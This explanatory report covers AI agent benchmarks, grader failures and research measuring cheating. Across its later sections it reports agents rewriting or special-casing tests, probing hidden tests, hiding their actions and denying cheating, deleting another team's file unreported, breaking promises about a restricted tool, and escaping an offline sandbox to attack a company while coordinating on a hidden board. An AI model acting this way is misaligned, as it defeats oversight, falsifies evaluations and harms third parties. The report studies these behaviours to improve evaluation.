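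Several groups then used custom harnesses to reach very high scores on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. They reported about 99% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Keeping the better of two results raises the average even when they differ only by luck, as with the private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena.

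*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 after it received manuals written by GPT-5.6. A player with prior knowledge from a manual no longer needs to discover the rules, which is the ability that ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test.

NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. NVIDIA didn't name the set of games in the headline, so these figures are hard to compare with the others.

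Better memory and a newer model both made a large difference to the higher of Astra's two scores. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that score to the harness, which preserved the model's reasoning and summarised its conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol also had these features in OpenAI's July experiment, but it scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. With the standard harness, the semi-private record rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra.

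ARC Prize now publishes two separately labeled scores. It uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to test what each can do with its developer's own memory features.

### What the low early scores measured

The launch scores partly reflected how the testers ran the models. The models lost their private reasoning after every move, and sometimes their record of early moves. Human players had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had tried and why, so they did not have to work out the game again before each action.

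Besides their problems with memory, the early models had trouble learning some of the games. With both settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 38.3% on the public games, while OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on them. Opus 4.6 failed one game completely even with the Duke harness.

In the comparison that accompanied the launch, humans solved 100% of the environments and AI scored below 1%, but the two figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two people finished each game. The AI figure is an average that penalises slow play and unfinished levels. On that scale, an average tester scores an estimated 48%, at least on the public games.

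The formula also pushes low scores towards zero. A player must finish each level before trying the next, so a weak player never reaches the levels that count most, and squaring cuts the credit for slow play. To see how strong the effect is, suppose a game has five levels and an agent has the same chance of passing each one it reaches.

| Chance of passing each level | Score at human efficiency | Score with twice as many actions |
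|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 11.9% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 68.6% | 17.1% |
| 99% | 96.4% | 24.1% |

An agent that passes a fifth of the levels it reaches, taking twice as many actions as people do, scores 0.5%, the same as Opus 4.6, the best model at launch. Many other combinations of pass rate and efficiency give the same score, so Opus 4.6 may not have passed a fifth of the levels it reached. But the example shows that a model can have ability well above zero and still score close to zero. If the agent's chance of passing each level rises to 90% and it takes as few actions as people do, it scores 69%.

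### A contest without internet access

Commercial models play the semi-private games over the internet, so a developer could in principle record the games and train on them. The foundation's contest prevents this by running teams' programs offline on the hidden games. Teams must publish their code to receive a prize.

Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. The foundation announced the results on 4 December. Nobody has claimed the grand prize, which, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, goes to the first eligible agent to score 100%.

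Limited computing power makes the contest harder than the official tests of commercial models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one of the leading systems, which had nine hours on a single graphics card. The system uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit. Its agents try a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. They record which rules they have confirmed or ruled out in files that remain available when the model's working memory fills up. The system does not train on the test games while it plays them.

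Frieder's best entry scored 75.56 on Kaggle's public leaderboard, the ranking contestants see while the contest is running. This is not a score on the 25 public games. Kaggle uses a separate ranking to decide the winners, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Tufa Labs' 72.56%.

These results make it unlikely that memorising games explains most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3. They are weaker evidence of general ability, because the teams built their systems for this contest. Some entries also used reinforcement learning to improve their models beforehand. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices working together, none of them decisive alone.

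One idea from the Duke harness, letting a model search its history of moves with code, kept proving useful. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who worked on that harness, and co-authors won the contest's best-paper prize with an approach that gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code. The idea came from a custom harness, but searching old records would help with many other long tasks.

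### Simulated company networks

AI agents solved a second hard test in about the same time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether an agent can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to succeed on the institute's small, weakly defended network.

On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models compromised the institute's hardest network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network's builders had hardened it and planted no way in. Both models did original security research during their attacks.

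The conditions favoured the models in some respects. The institute had turned off their safeguards, which would normally make them refuse such work. Nobody was defending the network, so an agent could act conspicuously or repeat failed attempts without being shut out. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than intended. The results therefore show what the models can do from that starting point against an undefended network, but not how often they would succeed from outside against a company whose staff were watching.

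### Why novelty did not buy more time

When ARC Prize awarded its first contest milestone prize, covering work up to the end of June, it wrote that the hidden games "can't be memorized". The later results are consistent with that. Hiding the games stops a model from recalling answers, but not from getting better at working out new games. The same is true of the simulated networks, where an agent that can find its own way in doesn't need to have seen the network before.

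Both tests also had a fixed level of difficulty. Once GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed attack, the success rate could no longer rank them. Adding defenders who respond to an attack or removing the accidental access would make the same network harder. For ARC-AGI-3, a table of raw action counts would separate two models that both score 100%, without any new games. The scoring formula stops giving extra credit at an efficiency of 1.15, but an agent that uses half as many actions as a human has an efficiency of 2.

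New games take longer to make than these took to solve. The foundation released its first three public games in July 2025 and the full test about eight months later, in March 2026. Astra reached 99.9% in under six months. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

The standard harness still separates the leading models, with Claude Fable 5.2 10.9 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and 31.4 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score 100% and 97.5% when they keep their reasoning, so most of the 20.5-point gap between them on the standard harness comes from how well each plays with only its own notes.

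## Rewards and graders, and how they go wrong

In ARC-AGI-3, the game registers when a player finishes a level. Most work people want from agents has no such signal, so a grader has to decide whether the agent fixed the bug or booked the right flight. Graders sometimes reject correct work or accept failed work.

### Five kinds of grader

Unit tests run the agent's code on chosen inputs and check the results, so they miss any fault that those inputs don't trigger. For example, if a function should turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged, but every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a similar gap in KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast code for graphics cards. Its grader tested programs on many random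 numbers but never varied the arrays' shape or memory layout, and it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

Other graders check the final state of the environment, such as the bookings in an airline's database. The agent can then take any route to the goal, but the grader misses damage outside the part of the state it checks. For example, a grader that checks only for the new booking will miss the agent's cancellation of someone else's. Final-state graders can also miss poor methods. Xuan et al. point out that a coding agent can pass every test with a brittle repair that no colleague could review. They find that many interactive benchmarks record the whole episode but score only its outcome.

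When the task is to find information, a grader can compare the answer with a reference answer. An exact comparison rejects "seven" if the reference is "7". A looser comparison that accepts any answer containing the reference also accepts "not 7" and a list of every number from 1 to 100.

A language model that applies a marking scheme can recognise different wordings of the same answer, but it also makes mistakes. In WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, the model judge accepted empty replies to questions that had no answer. A model can also reward something irrelevant. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which the model that scored replies during training gave higher scores to those that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the trained models learned to mention them.

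Human graders can recognise a good solution that nobody expected, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two groups of people separately judged the same 104 episodes and agreed on 85.6% of the verdicts. This sample was harder than usual because it included every episode on which two AI judges had disagreed.

### Rewarding success or progress

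A reward is sparse if the agent receives it rarely, for example only after completing the whole task, as in the Django repair. Sparse rewards set a clear standard for a test, but they can make learning difficult. Barber and Denain explain that common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and favour whatever the better ones did. If every attempt scores 0, none is better than the others. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has only a 6% chance.

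Developers can add smaller rewards for progress, which is called shaping. Suppose a designer wants an agent to leave a maze, and the agent starts 20 steps from the door. It earns 1 for reaching the door and 0.1 for every step that brings it closer, so walking straight to the door earns 20 × 0.1 + 1 = 3. If stepping away carries no penalty, though, the agent can earn more by stepping back and forth inside the maze. Doing so for 1,000 steps earns 500 × 0.1 = 50.

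Here the designer can fix the problem by subtracting 0.1 from the reward for every step away from the door. More generally, the designer can give each state s a number Φ(s) that measures progress, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. As before, γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less. If Φ is zero once the episode ends, the intermediate terms cancel and the additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the best strategy is the same as without shaping.

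This guarantee covers only rewards of that form, and designers often use simpler kinds of partial credit. Suppose 38 of the 40 tests for a software repair pass before the agent begins. If the reward is the share of tests that pass, an agent that changes nothing earns 95%. Partial credit in a benchmark has the same problem, even if nobody trains on the benchmark.

### How grading errors change a score

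Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really completes. Then

measured success = p × (share of correct work accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of failed work accepted).

Suppose the agent completes 40% of its tasks, and the grader accepts 95% of correct work and 10% of failed work. The measured score is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 44%. Rejecting correct work lowers the score by 2 points and accepting failed work raises it by 6, so the measured score is only 4 points above the true rate.

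Now suppose the agent learns to get half of its failures past the grader. Its score rises to 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 68%, although it still completes only 40% of the tasks. An agent that completes 50% without exploiting the grader would score only 52.5% with the original error rates. Measuring error rates in advance doesn't help if they change with the agent. A tester who corrected the 68% using the old rates would calculate a true success rate of (0.68 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), which is still about 68%.

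Accepting failed work inflates the scores of weak agents most, because they fail more often. At the original rates, an agent that completes 10% of its tasks gains 9 points from accepted failures and loses half a point from rejected successes. An agent that completes 95% gains half a point and loses almost 5. Near the top of a benchmark, wrongly rejected work can therefore be mistaken for a limit on what models can do.

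### Correct work that graders reject

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited 150 published episodes that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed each agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed the disputed episodes and a sample of the rest, without seeing the models' verdicts.

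| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 |

In all, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). One WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader rejected its answer. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant ran into a broken search engine and then a page designed to block bots.

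WorkArena's grader checks particular records and fields in a business system. The audit found no errors in its 24 verdicts, but with so small a sample the true error rate could be as high as about 12%. The overall error rate also depends on the reviewers. On the 104 episodes that all four reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups.

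These percentages are shares of failed episodes, so their effect on a score depends on how often agents fail. If a benchmark reports 44% success and 10.7% of the failures were correct work, the grader wrongly rejected about 6% of all episodes (10.7% of 56%). True success would then be about 50% if every pass was genuine, but the researchers did not audit any passes.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found two ways that tests reject correct fixes. Of the 138 tasks it examined, 35.5% had tests that required the solution to be written in one particular way, such as with a specific function name. Another 18.8% had tests that checked for things the task description did not mention. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematics library. The description covered only one of the faults but the tests covered all three, so models often made the requested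 fix and still failed.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign of contamination. The share of correct work that a grader accepts can therefore depend on what a model has memorized, so applying the same correction to every model's score would be wrong. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination.

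A grader can also become less accurate after a benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section had stopped working because real websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. The broken tasks lowered a leading open agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

### Failed work that graders accept

Zhu and colleagues turned the known problems of agent benchmarks into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used ones. In seven, the grader did not reliably detect whether the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten had faulty tasks, which an agent could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it. All ten had gaps in how their results were reported, and the developers of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design.

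On τ-bench, which tests customer service, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. A good agent checks the rules and refuses, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes all these tasks and scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On another 2% of airline tasks, the grader only searches the agent's reply for a piece of text, so an agent that copies out the whole database passes those too.

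The most serious fault was in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on paid programming jobs. Its tests were stored in the same file system as the agent's work, where the agent could replace them and score 100% without completing any of the jobs. This does not show that any published score was obtained that way.

CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in websites, shows how much a checklist can help. One of its graders searched a log for a command that a successful attack would contain, without checking that the command had run. Zhu and colleagues found that this error overstated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points, and they fixed the grader before the benchmark's developers had finished their work.

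Agents can benefit from these faults without trying to deceive the grader, because its tests can miss mistakes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found agents had passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect repairs, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

### How often agents cheat

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents deliberately get around a grader. They took programming tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and changed the tests to contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. In one version, they changed a single expected result, so that a function described as returning 2 had to return 3. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told agents to follow the instructions rather than the tests and not to modify the tests.

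Since p is zero on these tasks, the measured score is the share of failed work that the grader accepts. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Some agents edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, while newer OpenAI models improved less.

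Agents may cheat less on ordinary tasks, where honest work can succeed. Zhong and colleagues also let agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests they had failed, which gave them a reason and an opportunity to look for another way to pass. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate across all the models on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

METR looks for cheating in ordinary tests of ability. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR's researchers inspected unusually high scores on a set of machine-learning tasks. In three groups of tasks where they found cheating, they then read every run and found many more attempts, most of which had not shown up in the scores because they had failed. On another set of tasks, the maximum score was 1, so cheating runs scored no higher than honest successes, and the researchers had a second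 model flag suspicious runs. Inspecting high scores and using a second model both produced many false alarms.

A year later, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's summary before publication.

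METR had intended to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

In the earlier example, the score depends heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Of every 100 episodes, the grader correctly passes 38 and wrongly passes 30. If the tester finds all 30 and counts them as failures, the score is 38%. Leaving them out gives 38/70, or 54%, and counting them as passes gives 68%. These scores measure different things. Counting cheats as failures shows how often the agent did the work honestly, but it may understate how often the agent could have done so if cheating had been impossible.

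In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. Most of the models did not admit it when asked.

A newer survey shows large differences between models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for models from several companies.

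| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The 25 scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. The margins of error are wide: the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test cannot reliably distinguish it from Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is still far too large to be noise. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private and pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

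Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent reached its goal by breaking an obvious limit, and a check of free disk space would not have detected the violation. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and GPT-5's 76% on ImpossibleBench doesn't measure progress, because the tests use different definitions of cheating and different tasks, and only ImpossibleBench's tasks make honest success impossible.

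### Which remedies work

The simplest checks take almost no effort. A tester can run one agent that does nothing and another that acts at random. Any points they earn come from a flaw in the grader or from luck, and a do-nothing agent would have exposed τ-bench's problem at once. Zhu and colleagues also recommend running a known correct solution, which shows that a task is possible. These checks can't find every fault, because a do-nothing agent doesn't search for loopholes and one correct solution doesn't show that the grader will accept others.

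Keeping the grader where the agent can't reach it prevents the kind of fault found in SWE-Lancer. The tester also has to protect the answers. KernelBench once left correct results in the graphics card's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. This mainly reduced cheating by models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing tests, and was less effective against models that wrote code to recognise the tests. Hiding tests also makes it harder for an agent to discover that a test requires something the task description left out. SWE-bench Verified has always hidden its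 tests, including ones that rejected correct repairs.

Instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but not reliably. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Under the strictest wording, OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time. In one set of results that MIRI reports, the rate of reward hacking was 80% under the original prompt and 95% under a prompt that asked for only the methods the task's designer probably intended. An agent that rarely cheats under carefully chosen instructions may also behave differently for a user who writes less careful ones.

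Letting agents end the episode by asking for human help worked better for some models. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The option slightly lowered scores on the original tasks.

Testers can also read the record of each episode or have a model do it. Monitoring models caught 86–89% of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's shorter LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on its SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files. In the earlier example, where true success is 40% and cheating raises the score to 68%, catching 65% of the false passes would lower the score to 48.5%, and catching 42% would lower it to 55.4%. False alarms would then take points away from honest work. Monitors also need good records. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*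 reports that removing the screenshots reduced the number of wrongly rejected solutions found from 14 to 8 for one AI judge and from 10 to 6 for the other.

Even with these measures, tests need continual repair. OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The 2026 audit, with at least six engineers per problem, found that many faulty tasks remained. People who build environments for AI companies told Barber and Denain that the first version of a grader rarely resists reward hacking and that graders need many rounds of revision. All this work makes reliable tasks more expensive.

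### Whether interaction makes cheating easier

An agent that answers a fixed question can recall a leaked answer, guess, or write something that misleads a model judge. An agent in an environment can do the same, and may also be able to edit files, run programs, explore a network and learn from failed attempts. On ImpossibleBench's tasks with one altered result, GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time on LiveCodeBench, where it wrote a single file without tools, and 76% of the time on SWE-bench, where it had tools and a whole repository. The SWE-bench tasks are also longer and more complicated, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

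Faisal describes a more extreme case from July 2026. OpenAI agents in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A set of written questions could not have given the agents the opportunity to escape or coordinate.

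But interaction also leaves more evidence. A model that recalls a leaked answer may produce the same text as one that worked it out. An agent that changes a test or opens a file of solutions has to act, and the environment can record the action. The record has to be kept where the agent can't alter it, because an agent may try to hide what it did, as The Decoder reports GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do.

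## When the test is also the training ground

Reinforcement learning requires a score that separates good attempts from bad ones, and a test's grader already produces one. Anyone who can run an environment as a test can therefore also use it to train a model, including one that will later take the same test.

### From a score to a training update

Li and colleagues describe a widely used training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. A model attempts the same task several times, the grader scores each attempt, and a program turns the scores into "advantages":

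advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a model tries the Django repair eight times and passes twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58. The program adjusts the model to make the text and commands from the passing attempts more likely and those from the failures less likely. If one of the passing repairs had a fault that the tests missed, the program reinforces it as strongly as the correct one.

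Developers want environments mainly for training. An employee of a company that builds them told Barber and Denain in early 2026 that there was perhaps 10 to 20 times as much demand for training as for benchmarking. The estimate comes from one of 18 interviewees and leaves out the environments that AI companies build for themselves.

Similar tasks suit both training and testing. Several interviewees wanted training tasks that a model passes at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. A test also needs tasks that models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Some training environments are adapted directly from tests. For example, the company Prime Intellect offers bounties for new environments, including versions of prominent benchmarks.

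### Practising on lookalikes

A developer can train a model for a test without seeing its hidden tasks. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation describes how this could be done for its two earlier benchmarks, the coloured-grid puzzles ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A model writes new puzzles in the same format as the public ones and tries to solve them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process, which can produce millions of puzzles.

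The number of practice puzzles determines how much of the hidden test will be unfamiliar. Suppose each puzzle follows one of 100,000 rules, and the generator and the hidden test both draw rules at random. After practising on 10,000 puzzles, the model would find the rules new in about 90% of the hidden puzzles. After a million, that share would fall to about 0.005%, so the model would have practised nearly every rule in the test even though no hidden puzzle had leaked.

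This undermines the benchmark's purpose. The 2019 paper that introduced ARC-AGI-1 defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs a particular task. A model that has practised on a million similar puzzles acquired the skill before the test began, and its score doesn't show how much practice it needed.

### The evidence from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

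The foundation believes that leading models had practised in this way, deliberately or not. Its published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received each puzzle as a grid of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours the digits stand for. Yet the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both colours are correct. Someone who knew the ten colours but matched them to digits at random would get both right about once in 90 attempts.

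So the model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training. But this material was widely available, since ARC-AGI-1 had been public since 2019 and the 2025 contest alone attracted 1,455 teams and 90 papers. A model could learn the colour code from ordinary web pages without practising on generated puzzles. The quotation does not show that Google trained Gemini 3 on lookalike puzzles, that any private puzzle leaked, or that the model would have scored lower without this knowledge. It also concerns only one company's model.

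People train on generated puzzles, at least in the contests. The winning team in 2025, from NVIDIA, combined generated training data with further training during the test, but scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model of 4 billion parameters.

The foundation also reports that, as of March 2026, language models that answered without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, so reading about the puzzles is not enough to solve them. Reasoning during the test made a large difference, but it's unclear from the scores whether the models had learned to reason in general or had practiced the kinds of reasoning these puzzles require.

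### Overfitting to tasks and to a whole domain

The foundation distinguishes two ways preparation can make a score misleading. In task-specific overfitting, developers build or train an agent with knowledge of particular tasks and then test it on those tasks. In domain-specific overfitting, they prepare an agent for a whole type of task, for example by training it on thousands of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games or writing strategies for such games into its harness. The agent can then do well on unseen games without getting better at anything else.

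The simplified table below shows the scores that would distinguish these cases from a broader ability.

| What the model has learned | Public tasks | Hidden tasks of the same type | Other types of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The particular tasks | High | Low | Low |
| The type of task | High | High | Low |
| A broader ability | High | High | High |

If an agent was trained on one type of task, testing it on hidden tasks of the same type can't show whether it has mastered only that type or has a broader ability. To find out, a tester needs a type of task that the developer did not train for.

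As with a model that has mastered Sudoku, this is a fault only if someone takes the score as evidence of a broader ability. The foundation objects because it wants to measure how well a system handles problems that nobody prepared it for.

### Whether varied practice builds general ability

Many developers hope that training in enough different environments will produce abilities that carry over to new ones. Barber and Denain quote Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote in a review of 2025 that models trained on many checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". Li and colleagues write that expanding the range of environments pushes agents to generalise more broadly, but they leave it to future research to determine how ability grows with the number and kind of environments. They also report that researchers have studied how to check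 an environment for correctness much more than how to measure the diversity of a collection of them.

The foundation took a more sceptical view in *ARC-AGI-3*, published in spring 2026. It argued that reasoning models can automate a domain if they already know enough about it and training can supply exact feedback on their answers. On this view, a model trained in a thousand environments has learned a thousand kinds of reasoning, and someone has to build another environment for the next domain.

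The experiments described earlier give each side some support. In RLVE, adding training environments improved models' results in held-out ones, which suggests that the environments taught more than their own tasks. However, the held-out environments also posed written problems with checkable answers, so they were new tasks in a familiar format. Training on Reasoning Gym's algebra problems, by contrast, lowered a model's score on visual puzzles. A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

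A higher score on a new benchmark may also come from how the model formats its answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares a model before and after a short period of reinforcement learning, under strict and lenient marking. Accuracy rose a lot under strict marking but much less under lenient marking. The share of answers enclosed in the expected tags also rose a lot. The researchers found the same pattern on a different dataset, so the improvement that carried over was partly a habit of writing answers where the grader would find them.

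To test this explanation, the researchers looked inside the model for patterns of activity that training had strengthened. Most of these related to arithmetic symbols, mathematical markup and breaks between steps of reasoning. Patterns representing the objects and units in the problems had weakened. When the researchers added the strengthened patterns to the original model without training it, its scores matched the trained model's under both kinds of marking, within the margin of error. The finding applies to a short training run, and a longer one may teach more. It still suggests an easy precaution for transfer experiments, which is to report scores under lenient marking as well.

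GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, the most impressive recent result on unfamiliar tasks. The result counts against the foundation's view from the spring that models cope badly with new domains. But the game format had been public since July 2025, long enough for any developer to generate practice games, so we can't tell from the score alone whether Astra learned to play during the test or had practised on similar games beforehand.

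### Learning what the grader rewards

Training in many environments may also teach a model to work out how its grader will judge it. Researchers call this reward-seeking, which differs from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. In a well-known case of reward hacking, an agent steered a boat in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model might notice that it could write the expected test results into its code, and solve the task properly only because it thinks a grader would probably catch the shortcut.

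Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that wants a high score and a model that wants to help the user do the same thing whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

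gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A).

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither made for better code. The invented documents described preferences but never showed an AI model acting on them, so they gave the model no behaviour to imitate.

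Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one capabilities-focused training run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set two of the others against each other, the average gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to stated preferences in general.

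Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish its task without it. Some copies had learned from the documents that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the opposite.

| Share of episodes in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
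|---|---|---|
| Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents said the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. Both groups of early copies broke their promises much less often than the original early version. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty made all the copies more honest, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either group's rate.

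To check the method, the researchers trained separate models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. It also gave a much higher reading for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward hack than for the unmodified model. In one style of code, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the trained version and 33 for the unmodified one. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the reading changed far less for a second model trained to reward hack, based on Kimi K2.5. That second model's developers had also judged that it had taken up hacking less strongly.

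These results come from a single training run of a model that is now old, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more responsive to its grader, but nobody has shown which difference between the two training runs explains the result.

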